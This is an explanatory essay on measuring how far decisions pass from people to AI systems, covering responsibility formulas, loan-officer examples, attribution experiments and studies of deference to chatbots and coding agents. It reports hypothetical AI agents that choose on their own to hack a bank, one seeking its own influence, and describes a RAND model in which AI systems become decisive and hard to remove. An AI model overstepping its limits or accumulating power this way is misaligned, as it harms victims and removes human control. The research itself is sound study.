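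*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) adapts this approach to decisions that people and AI systems make together. It compares the policy the parties followed with alternatives, considers what each party knew, and reduces blame according to the expected cost of deciding under each policy. An officer's blame for missing a forged payslip might then depend on how much it would have cost to check every payslip.

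According to *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility in experiments. But Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out people's intentions and the other actions open to them, both of which matter for moral responsibility. Intentions also matter for identifying the decider. When the officer alone has the final say, her degree is 1 for every loan, including those she signs without paying attention.

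The model's recommendation has degree 1 for an approval if the bank officer would have refused given the opposite advice, and degree 0 if she would have approved whatever the model advised. The bank can't tell which is true from the record of a single approval, so it has to compare many decisions.

### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose the officer, working alone, would agree with the model on 850 of 1,000 applications, but agrees on 980 after seeing its advice. If the advice never moves her away from the model, she changed her decision in 130 of the 150 cases where she would have disagreed, or about 87%.

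Suppose a loan officer nearly always gives way when she disagrees with a model, so she overrides it on only 2% of applications. A colleague who never gives way has the same override rate if he would agree with the model on 980 of 1,000 applications without seeing its advice. He might agree that often because he learned lending from the people whose past decisions trained the model. A bank that records only final decisions can't distinguish the two officers by their override rates.

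To distinguish them, the bank needs to know what each officer would have decided alone. It could ask officers to write down a decision before the recommendation appears, though an officer who has committed to a decision in writing may be more reluctant to change it. Or it could hide the recommendation on randomly chosen files and compare the decisions on those files with the rest.

The second method gives only totals, so the bank has to assume which way advice moves people. An officer who distrusts the model may sometimes do the opposite of what it recommends. If she did that on 10 of the 850 files where she would have agreed with it, then only 10 of her 20 overrides came from the 150 files where she would have disagreed, and she followed the model on the other 140. So 87% is the lowest figure consistent with these totals, and the true figure could be as high as 100%.

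She can give way without deferring. The recommendation may have made her look at the file again and notice a debt she had missed, in which case the advice changed her judgement without replacing it. The bank could test whether she is deferring by mixing some deliberately bad recommendations in with the good ones. If she gives way to the bad ones just as often, she is probably not checking the recommendations against the file.

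The policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), suggests tracking over time how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the system handles. A trend is more informative than a single rate, but a falling override rate could still mean that the model has improved. The fall is better evidence of deference if people working without the model disagree with it as much as before.

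### The unpredictable part of a decision

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, wanted a measure that would help people design systems. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they object that Chockler and Halpern's formula applies to one known set of past actions. A designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average to future decisions, when neither the person nor the machine is fully predictable.

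Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. If X can take several values x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the machine's recommendation and Z the final decision. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains, on average, for someone who knows the recommendation. The person's share of responsibility is then

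Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

The person's share is 0 if the recommendation determines the decision and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict it. Douer and Meyer credit the remaining uncertainty to the person because they assume the system has no other source of noise.

We can apply this to the loan officer if we assume that she approves half of all applications and is equally likely to disagree with a recommendation to approve and a recommendation to refuse. The entropy of her decision is then 1 bit, so her share equals H(Z|Y). If she disagrees with a proportion d of the recommendations, this is

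H(Z|Y) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂ (1 − d).

Before she sees the advice, d is 0.15 and her share is 0.41 + 0.20 = 0.61. After she sees it, d is 0.02 and her share is 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.14. The table compares her with three other officers who also approve half of their applications.

| Officer | Agrees with the model | Share by the entropy measure |
|---|---|---|
| The loan officer before seeing the advice | 85% | 0.61 |
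| The loan officer after seeing the advice | 98% | 0.14 |
| Her colleague, who would have agreed on 98% anyway | 98% | 0.14 |
| An officer who flips a coin | 50% | 1 |
| An officer who always does the opposite | 0% | 0 |

The first figure is odd because an officer who hasn't seen the advice decides without the model's help, yet her share is only 0.61. The missing 0.39 arises because she and the model often reach the same conclusion about the same applicant. Douer and Meyer designed the measure for people who do see the machine's output, but it counts agreement as influence for them too. The colleague's share is 0.14 even though the model never changed his mind. So in this example, the entropy measure distinguishes the two officers no better than the override rate does.

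The bank could fix this by intervening on the recommendations, displaying randomly chosen ones on a set of practice files. A random recommendation has nothing to do with the applicant, so if the officer's decisions matched it more than half the time, it must have influenced her. Her own judgement would conflict with about half of these recommendations. If she still gave way in 87% of conflicts, she would disagree with about 7% of the recommendations, and her share would be about 0.35. Her colleague would disagree with half of them, and his share would be 1. She might give way less often if she noticed that some of the advice was absurd, so the bank would have to use files where either recommendation was believable.

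But random recommendations would not correct the coin-flipper's score. Her share is 1 because the recommendation doesn't help predict a coin flip, and Douer and Meyer's definition makes her fully responsible for the output. This is defensible as a causal claim, since she chose to flip the coin and the model had no influence. But her approvals don't follow her reasons for lending, so in the earlier two-by-two table she would be in the same cell as the officer who signs everything. The officer who always does the opposite of the recommendation still has a share of 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can work out her decision. If an officer approved every application, the formula would divide zero by zero.

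The measure therefore shows how much of a person's decisions the model's output leaves unexplained. Finding out whether her reasons explain the rest takes a separate test. If she disagrees with the model more often when a payslip looks forged or an applicant has just lost her job, her disagreements probably reflect judgement. If she were flipping a coin, they would be unrelated to the contents of the file.

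### Why a sensible person may contribute little

Douer and Meyer apply their measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to an operator. The operator and the machine each make a noisy observation of a different property of the object. How well each can tell targets from non-targets depends on the distance between its average reading for targets and its average reading for non-targets, measured in standard deviations. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator knows how good the machine is and combines its classification with her own observation in the best possible way.

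Even so, her share is often small. When she and the machine have the same priorities, her share falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to zero if it is more than three times as sensitive. If they are equally sensitive, her share is about 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind. Her share also rises when the machine's priorities differ from hers, because she relies on it less. When the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, a large difference between their priorities about avoiding hits on non-targets can raise her share from under 10% to 40–50%.

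In this model, her share is the same whether the weapon needs her permission to fire or fires unless she stops it, because she has the same information and makes the same choices either way. The model leaves out time pressure, which could easily make the distinction matter in a real attack.

Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that she will contribute much. In their example, she has formal authority over every target, but like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, she often does best to follow a better-informed adviser. So if a bank finds that its officer's share is 0.14, it can't conclude that she is neglecting her job, because the job itself may leave her little to add.

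In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the predictions for ideal operators on real people. In two laboratory experiments, participants classified items with the help of better or worse systems. The predicted shares correlated strongly with the shares calculated from participants' behavior, except when people who were bad at the task relied too little on a system that was much better than they were. These people contributed more than the model predicted but made the results worse, so increasing a person's share is a poor goal in itself. (The paper's expanded formula for the measure contains a misprint. Its numerator should be H(X,Y) − H(Y), where X is the person's choice.)

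### Groups that can settle a matter

Committees, boards and electorates make many decisions as groups. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study who can settle a matter within such groups in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

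Suppose the bank has a credit committee of five people who decide by majority vote. Any three can approve a loan, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up of people. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose decisions to AI, and the committee can illustrate each of them.

Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people have a role in deciding. If the bank automates some of the committee's work and cuts the committee to three members, there are only three minimal coalitions, each with two people.

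In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide. If they take two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one consists entirely of people. If they take a third seat, the two remaining people can't approve anything by themselves, while the three AI systems can approve whatever they agree on. A bank that counted only the seats people had lost would miss that the third replacement has a much larger effect than the first two on which group can decide without the other.

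In AI agenda control, the AI system has no vote but influences which options reach the people who vote. All five committee members still vote, and every minimal coalition still consists only of humans, but a program chooses which applications they vote on.

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A human dictator would also fit that description, so it matters who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. Boudreaux gives practical reasons why people might be unable to recover from such a state if AI systems were in control. The systems would have to agree to give up power, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing systems from many institutions at once would be costly.

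Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters. Such a rule would prevent the committee from losing its human majority without anyone noticing. But it would not show whether members think for themselves, since three people who copied an AI system's recommendations without reading the files would satisfy it. The bank would also need to measure how often members defer to the system.

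### Decisions about what the decider sees

Any measure that starts from the options a person saw can miss agenda control. Suppose 1,400 people apply for loans, and a program rejects 400 of them before the loan officer sees any files. She then decides the remaining 1,000. Her override rate, her degree of responsibility for each approval and her share by the entropy measure depend only on those 1,000 files. If she read each one carefully and never deferred to the model, all three measures could make her appear to be in charge of lending, although she had no say about 400 applicants.

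Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people don't know about the options that an AI system has excluded. A person can have the same kind of influence without AI, as when a subordinate decides which projects to put before his superior or a secretary decides which letters the minister reads.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) develops a measure that comes closer to this kind of influence, for agents that move in a shared space. The measure quantifies how much one agent reduces the actions open to another, as when one car boxes in another, and it treats human and automated agents alike. Applying it to loans would require a list of the options the officer would otherwise have had, but under agenda control she does not see those options.

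The bank does have such a list, because it knows who applied. It could include the program when it works out which groups can settle an application. An approval requires both the program and the officer to pass the application, while the program can reject anyone alone. This shows what power each has, but not how often the program's power changes the result. To estimate that, the bank could send the officer a random sample of 40 rejected files, mixed in with the files she normally reviews. If she approved 10 of them, she would probably have approved about 100 of all 400 rejected files. She may agree with the other 300 rejections, but the program decided those too, since she never considered them.

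A sample of this kind can reveal only options that someone recorded. If an online form tells people they are unlikely to qualify and they give up before applying, the officer has no file to read.

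## Whom people name as the decider, and when they feel they decided

Someone whose loan application fails will probably never see the bank's override rate, so she judges who decided and who is to blame from the account she hears of what happened. Psychologists study judgements like hers by giving people short invented stories and asking them to rate each party. They also study how it feels to decide, and whether that feeling changes when a machine does part of the work.

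### An AI system that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies that used variations of one story. In the basic version, a man named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system considers various options, chooses to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and causes millions of dollars in losses.

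About 690 people from the UK and the US took part across the five studies, and each read one version. They rated every party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen them. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution. This question is a form of the but-for test, so a low rating means the outcome depended heavily on that party.

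The 50 people in the first study saw only the basic version. They gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and Henry 42.2, and they blamed the AI more, at 78.4 against 45. The later studies changed who did what. The table shows the average causal rating for each party and, in brackets, how likely participants thought the losses would have been without that party.

| What happens in the story | Henry | AI system | Developer |
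|---|---|---|---|
| Henry asks for the hack | 82.0 (24) | 62.2 (22) | – |
| Henry asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 50.9 (41) | 79.5 (19) | – |
| The AI chooses both to seek money and to hack | 48.0 (48) | 78.1 (29) | – |
| The AI asks for the hack, and Henry carries it out | 84.4 (29) | 56.3 (31) | – |
| The AI asks for money, and Henry chooses to hack | 92.7 (23) | 27.4 (46) | – |
| Henry asks for the hack, using an AI that its developer knew could help attack banks | 85.7 (59) | 54.3 (24) | 77.9 (29) |
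| Henry asks for money, and an AI that its developer tested too little chooses to hack | 38.1 (57) | 73.3 (19) | 81.8 (28) |
| Henry asks for the hack, and the story divides the AI into a language model and a tool | 88.7 (20) | model 51.8 (21), tool 56.7 (19) | – |
| Henry asks for money, and the divided AI chooses to hack | 25.0 (31) | model 68.7 (24), tool 78.4 (21) | – |

The first three rows come from Study 2, which varied how much the AI chose. People rated Henry as the greater cause when he chose both the goal and the means, but rated the AI higher when it chose the means. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. In that version, Henry told the system that he hoped to raise funds for a political campaign but didn't ask it for anything, and the system concluded that money would increase its own influence. His average blame was still 49.4, almost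 the same as when he asked for money. Individual ratings varied widely, so this average doesn't mean that most people thought him half to blame.

### What the ratings follow

When Henry asked for the hack, people thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without him or without the AI, but they rated him about 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. By Chockler and Halpern's formula, Henry and the AI would each have a degree of responsibility of 1, because the hack needed both of them. So people who rate causes must be considering something besides how much the losses depended on each of them. Blame may be part of it, since the gap in blame was twice as large, with ratings of 86.7 for Henry and 47.4 for the AI.

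The difference was even greater when the story included a developer who released the AI despite the results of its own security tests. People then rated Henry highest as a cause, even though they thought the losses were fairly likely without him. They may have assumed that another user would have asked for the same thing, which would make Henry like the assassin whose colleague was ready to fire.

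People don't seem to simply pick whoever is closest to the harm. When Henry asked for the hack, the AI was closer to the harm than he was but received a lower rating. The developer was further away than the AI but received a high rating in both versions. Breaking a rule seems to matter more than closeness, because the developer had cut corners both times. But it can't explain why people rated Henry higher than the AI when both took part in a crime.

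When the AI chose the means by telling Henry to infiltrate the bank, people rated Henry far higher for carrying out its instruction. The idea that people look for whoever chose the means therefore fits the versions in which Henry gives the instructions, but not this one. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an order and an AI system as bound to follow one. They contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, in which one human instructed another and people generally chose the one who carried out the act.

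On this reading, people look for whoever could have been expected to refuse the crime, which is close to a tracking account such as Fischer and Ravizza's. But the evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody in the five studies rated how free or controlled each party was. When people in the first study explained their ratings, 20% of the responses mentioned autonomy, 18% broken norms and 26% intention or foresight.

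Within the AI, a language model planned the hack and directed a tool that carried it out. People rated the tool higher than the model when Henry had asked only for money, so closeness to the harm may count after all when neither party is human. But the comparison is imperfect because the story described the tool as acting "autonomously".

In the versions where Henry asked only for money, the AI chose the means, broke the law and was closest to the harm, so all three explanations predict that people will rate it above Henry. Separating them would require a story in which the AI chooses a lawful investment that happens to lose its customers' money.

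### How much depends on the telling

In the basic story, the AI "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the bank, which comes close to telling readers who made the decision. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* tests how much such wording matters. People read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. One version made the AI the grammatical subject of the sentences about what it did, and the other presented it as an instrument. Both versions described the same events, but the wording affected how much responsibility people assigned.

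The number of parties in a story matters too. Henry's causal rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0 when the story divided the AI into two components, although he did the same thing. It also fell, to 38.1, when the story added a careless developer, even though in that version Henry had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, against the developer's expectations. People could give every party 100, but they seem to have divided causation as if there were a fixed amount. These comparisons call for caution because they are between separately recruited groups, and the people in the later studies were older, with an average age of about 45 instead of 38.

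Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. But the gap is a claim about who deserves to be held responsible, and people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The developer in the story had also ignored a warning or neglected its tests. Matthias worried about cases in which everyone had been careful, and none of the five studies included a careful developer.

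The studies therefore support the limited conclusion that people's attributions in a story about a deliberate crime change a great deal when a different party makes the choice. The exact ratings are much less informative, and a bank would have to test its own cases to learn how its customers would assign blame.

### Why other studies seem to disagree

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) expected people to blame humans most, corporations less and AI systems least. According to Carro and Lagnado, people did blame a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision in a farming story. This need not conflict with the finding that people blame an AI more than its user, because Stuart and Kneer compared parties who made the same decision, whereas Henry did something different from the AI he was using.

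In the bank story, too, people blamed an AI less than a person who made the same choice. An AI that chose to hack the bank received an average blame rating of 73.8, while Henry received 93.9 when he made that choice. People can therefore blame an AI more than the person who instructed it but less than they would blame a person in its place.

Self-driving cars are a more genuine exception. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people usually blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. This is possibly because crashes are rarely deliberate. People know from their own driving how easily attention lapses, and they may expect a machine not to have that weakness. They may also blame the car when they mean to blame its manufacturer, if the survey gives them no other way to do so. The crash and bank stories differ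 in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

Results from other settings are also mixed. Among the studies from 2025 that Carro and Lagnado review, one by Qiao and colleagues found that people rated humans and AI similarly on cause and blame in mental health care. Another, by Brailsford and colleagues, found that people attributed more of the responsibility to AI systems in everyday collaboration. So people don't always judge machines more leniently than humans, or always more harshly.

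Ownership may explain a further difference. In the experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed a piece of property more than its owner, even though the property could act. Henry only had access to a system that millions of people used, so he had less control over it than people would expect an owner to have. *The Double Standard of Ownership* also notes that asking about both parties may lead people to compare them. Someone asked about only one party might blame it more because no other target is available. Participants in the bank studies always answered questions about everyone in the story, so the results may understate how much people would blame an AI if nobody mentioned its user.

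### Measuring the feeling of having decided

Observers have only the story to go on, but the person who decides also has her own experience of deciding. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of being the one who decides, acts or brings about an outcome. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much control they felt or whether they caused an outcome. Their answers are judgements made afterwards and may reflect what people think they ought to say.

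To avoid this problem, many experimenters use a measure based on time. A participant presses a key, a tone follows, and she estimates either how long the gap was or when each event occurred. People tend to perceive a voluntary act and its outcome as closer together in time than they were, an effect called intentional binding. Experimenters usually treat a stronger effect as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

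People also misjudge the time of events they did not cause, so *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* subtracts each person's usual error. If a woman normally reports a tone 5 milliseconds late, but reports it 45 milliseconds early when her own key press causes it, her perception of the tone has moved 50 milliseconds towards the press.

This shift is a doubtful measure of authorship. Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, cites evidence that binding also occurs when a machine causes the outcome, and that it doesn't always differ between voluntary and passive movements. Binding may show that someone believes one event caused another, whoever started the sequence. In one experiment Toida cites, giving people a choice of action changed how much agency they reported but not their binding. In another, binding increased with the number of available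 actions.

The time measure, intentional binding, and people's reports of agency can change in opposite directions. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* found that binding weakened as people learned a task, whereas better performance generally goes with a stronger reported sense of agency. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) reviews several studies in which the two measures did not correlate, so researchers can't substitute one for the other.

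### When a machine does part of the work

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, asked what people feel when a computer acts on their instructions. In the first experiment, participants pressed the space bar to give a general instruction or one of four arrow keys to give a specific one. The computer then spoke a command in a synthetic voice, which led to an outcome. In the second experiment, the researchers used a game to make the outcome more meaningful and also asked participants directly whether they had caused it.

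People's time estimates suggested that they felt agency over the computer's initial response but not over the final outcome. Even so, they judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their command was specific. Specific instructions also mattered to observers of the bank hack, who rated Henry much higher as a cause when he asked for the hack than when he asked only for money.

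The measure itself may explain the missing effect on time estimates, because *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people acted together but not when a person acted with a computer. Binding can also be absent when people act with other people. Didion and colleagues based their first experiment on one by Pfister and colleagues, in which a leader pressed a button, a follower responded by pressing another, and neither person showed binding for the final outcome.

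More help from a machine often weakens people's sense of agency. In an earlier experiment that Didion and colleagues describe, a little computer assistance left it intact, but a lot reduced it, even when the assistance helped people reach their goals. A study of automated air traffic control found something similar, but other research has found that well-designed automation can strengthen the sense of agency. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft, attributes these conflicting results to how easily people select an action. A machine that does what its user was about to do anyway makes the choice feel smooth and keeps the sense of agency high, whereas one that overrides the user disrupts it.

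If that is right, a highly personalised AI system could make its user feel that its actions were her own even as her control over them declined. The draft's example is a hypothetical investor whose trading program has learned her habits so well that its trades feel like hers, including some that harm other investors. This is untested, because studies of automation have not measured felt agency and moral judgement together in such a setting. The Whispering Earring's wearers would be extreme examples, since its advice fits each of them perfectly.

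### Asking about the decision itself

Most experiments on the sense of agency concern movements and their effects, so they are of little help in understanding a loan officer who adopts a recommendation. She will feel that she pressed the approval key and that this released the money, but the bank wants to know whether the decision to approve was hers.

Kong proposes to measure the sense of agency separately for decisions, actions and outcomes, and defines agency over a decision as the experience of originating an intention and committing to it. This experience can occur without movement, as when someone decides to stay silent. A 2021 experiment gives the idea some support, since people reported about as much agency when they believed one of their thoughts had triggered a sound as when they believed a movement had.

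Kong's main prediction about AI is that its suggestions will reduce people's sense of having decided, but not their sense of having caused the outcome. To test this, an experimenter would ask people to choose silently between two options, sometimes unaided and sometimes by adopting an option that an AI system had strongly recommended. They would then rate how far they had originated the choice. These ratings would at least concern the decision rather than the outcome. Lower ratings after AI recommendations would suggest that people notice when advice displaces their own judgement.

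The ratings might stay the same because participants thought the matter through and agreed with the advice, or because they adopted it without noticing that they had stopped thinking. Kong hopes to measure an experience that comes before the act, but participants give their ratings after the decision, and people can sincerely explain choices they never made. Combining the ratings with deliberately bad recommendations would help show whether the people who feel they decided are also the ones who reject bad advice.

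### Why feeling that one decided is weak evidence

In a trick called forcing, a stage magician leads a spectator to a particular card while she feels that she picked it herself. He might make that card easier to notice or reach. Or he might ask her to point to one of two piles, then keep that pile if it contains the card and discard it if it doesn't, so her choice makes no difference to which card is left. Toida cites experiments with several such techniques in which people still reported choosing freely.

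A spectator who takes the easiest card to reach has still chosen it, so her feeling of having chosen freely isn't simply an illusion. Toida separates three things she might mean: that she decided, that she could have chosen otherwise, and that nobody guided her. She may be right that she decided but wrong that nobody guided her. Finding out whose reasons the choice followed requires knowing about the guidance, which she can't feel.

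We can put the strength of this evidence in numbers. Suppose that people feel they decided in 95% of cases where their own reasons settled the choice, and in 80% of cases where another party's reasons did. If the two kinds of case are equally common, then

P(her own reasons settled it | she feels she decided) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

Her feeling has raised the probability only from 50% to 54%. These figures are invented, and the feeling may be more reliable in ordinary life, since magicians choose methods that work. But we can't assume so without comparing the two rates.

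The feeling of having decided also depends on things unrelated to who decided. Toida describes experiments in which people reported less agency after failing to reach a goal, and others in which feedback about success or failure changed people's sense of agency even when their actions were nearly identical. A loan officer might likewise feel less responsible for the decision to approve a loan after the borrower defaults, though the default doesn't change who made it.

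A missing sense of agency is also poor evidence that someone did not decide. *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can feel little control even when they play a central causal role. Choices also tend to feel more like one's own when they come easily. Suppose the officer agrees with the model on file after file, then struggles for twenty minutes over one recommendation and rejects it. She may feel surest that she decided the easy files, where the model's recommendation might have been enough to determine the outcome, and least sure that she decided the one that would have gone the other way without her.

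## How decisions pass from people to AI systems in use

A café owner deciding whether to change her coffee supplier could ask an AI system to collect prices and reviews, or to recommend a supplier. She could also have it prepare an order and send it once she approves, or let it buy the coffee without asking her. She does progressively less across these four arrangements, so her part in causing the purchase shrinks. But how well the purchase follows her reasons can improve or worsen from any one arrangement to the next.

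### When the AI informs

If the AI only collects information, the owner compares the suppliers and picks one herself. On a causal account, the decision is hers. But suppose she refuses to buy from firms that underpay farmers, and the AI's summary leaves out a news report that one firm underpays them. If she picks that firm, her choice doesn't follow her reasons on this point, because she would have picked it whether or not it paid farmers properly.

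In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur, who builds software in government, describes a similar problem with public consultations. When many people respond to a proposed law, officials can use AI to sort the responses by theme. There is often no single correct way to sort them, and the themes affect which policies later seem reasonable. An official can therefore have less left to decide, even when they make the whole of the final decision themselves.

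A different policy would not prove that officials had lost any control, since different civil servants would also have sorted the responses differently. For this reason, benjosaur suggests considering the whole spread of outcomes instead of a single one. This is a better comparison, but it would miss an AI that had learned to sort just as the civil servants did, because the policies would stay the same even though the officials had stopped sorting the responses.

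### When the AI recommends

When the AI recommends a supplier, the owner can check the advice against her own view of the firms, or she can defer, adopting the advice in place of the judgement she would have reached on her own. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call uncritical deference to AI "cognitive surrender" and try to measure it in three experiments.

Shaw and Nave used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 others could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random.

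People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right on questions where its advice was correct and 31.5% right where it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when its advice was wrong they followed it 79.8% of the time. They were about 12 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than people who worked alone.

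Because Shaw and Nave intervened on the advice itself, the gap between 71.0% and 31.5% shows that the advice caused many of the answers. But people did not necessarily give up a judgement of their own in 79.8% of cases, because the wrong advice was an answer that many of them would have given anyway. We can estimate the smallest number of answers it changed. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 percentage points across all the questions. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't open it, the whole drop came from the 52.8% of questions on which they did. Accuracy on those questions therefore fell by

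14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 times out of 100. In at least 27 of those 80 cases, it turned a right answer into a wrong one. In the other 53 or so, people may have stopped thinking, or they may have made the same mistake on their own.

Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. By this measure, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong surrendered 73.2% of the time across the three experiments. In 19.7% of cases they rejected its advice and answered correctly, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive offloading". The label is odd, because they define offloading as using a tool to aid one's own reasoning, and these people had rejected the tool's advice.

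People in the first experiment had no feedback showing that the chatbot was unreliable, and popular chatbots usually answer short puzzles well, so the participants may have been sensible to trust it. The third experiment is partial evidence against this. Some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without payment or feedback. People can therefore scrutinise advice when they have a motive and can see it fail, but even these participants followed wrong advice more often than not.

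Each of these puzzles has one right answer, so everyone who wants to solve it has reason to give that answer. But in personal decisions, a good answer for one person may be a bad one for another.

### Asking an AI what to do and what to say

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for people handing over personal judgements. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. For example, someone who values a forest might ask an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment might misstate her position. This definition is close to a tracking account,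 since it depends on whether her judgements and acts follow her values.

A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case of handing over actions, a user leaves many decisions in several areas of life to the AI. On a test set that people also rated, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

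Users handed over value judgements to a severe degree in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, and the rate for severe handing over of actions was in the same range. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked the AI what to write to a romantic interest. It gave them complete messages with emojis, along with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. The users seemed to send the messages with little or no change.

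Someone who sends such a message has decided to send it, but she may not have decided what it says. Whether the message follows her reasons depends on whether she would have noticed and changed a sentence she didn't mean. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their values in only 0.018% of conversations, typically expressions of regret such as "it wasn't me". They consider this a likely lower bound, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. This is plausible, but counting expressions of regret can also produce an overestimate. If a message gets someone rejected, she has a motive to disown it, even if it said what she meant at the time.

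The figures also don't show that deferring to the AI was a mistake. Sharma and colleagues point out that deference isn't disempowering in itself, since children appropriately defer to their parents. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got higher approval than average. People may like handing decisions over, or they may at first approve of advice that they later regret. The main figures count conversations, not people, so they don't show whether a few users hand over most of their decisions or many users hand over one each.

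### When the AI acts after approval

Suppose the AI prepares the café's orders and sends each one when the owner clicks "approve". Her click is a cause of every order, but how far the orders follow her reasons depends on which orders she would refuse.

Some of the best data on this arrangement come from Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes and runs programs on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before changing a file or running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. The high rate suggests that many people click without reading, but a careful user might approve nearly as many, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. As with a loan officer's override rate, the figure alone isn't enough to distinguish careful users from careless ones.

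Users can also let the tool run without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared people who had signed up since September 2025 by how much they had used the tool. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the tool work and step in when something goes wrong.

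If that is right, the experienced users are like Frankfurt's coasting driver. But a record of settings and interruptions doesn't show whether anyone was watching in between. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also notes that part of the rise may come from people adjusting the settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the tool. People who reach 750 sessions are probably keener on it than those who gave up after ten, so the comparison doesn't establish that the same person becomes more willing to hand over decisions.

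The study also found that the longest stretches of unsupervised work had grown to more than forty minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. But time is a poor measure of decisions, because an agent might spend forty minutes carrying out one detailed instruction or settle several important questions in the first minute.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting in which "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". Software approves individual steps in the user's place. Anthropic has since made this setting the default for several kinds of subscription. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that in internal tests the software caught more dangerous actions than developers did when they clicked through the requests themselves.

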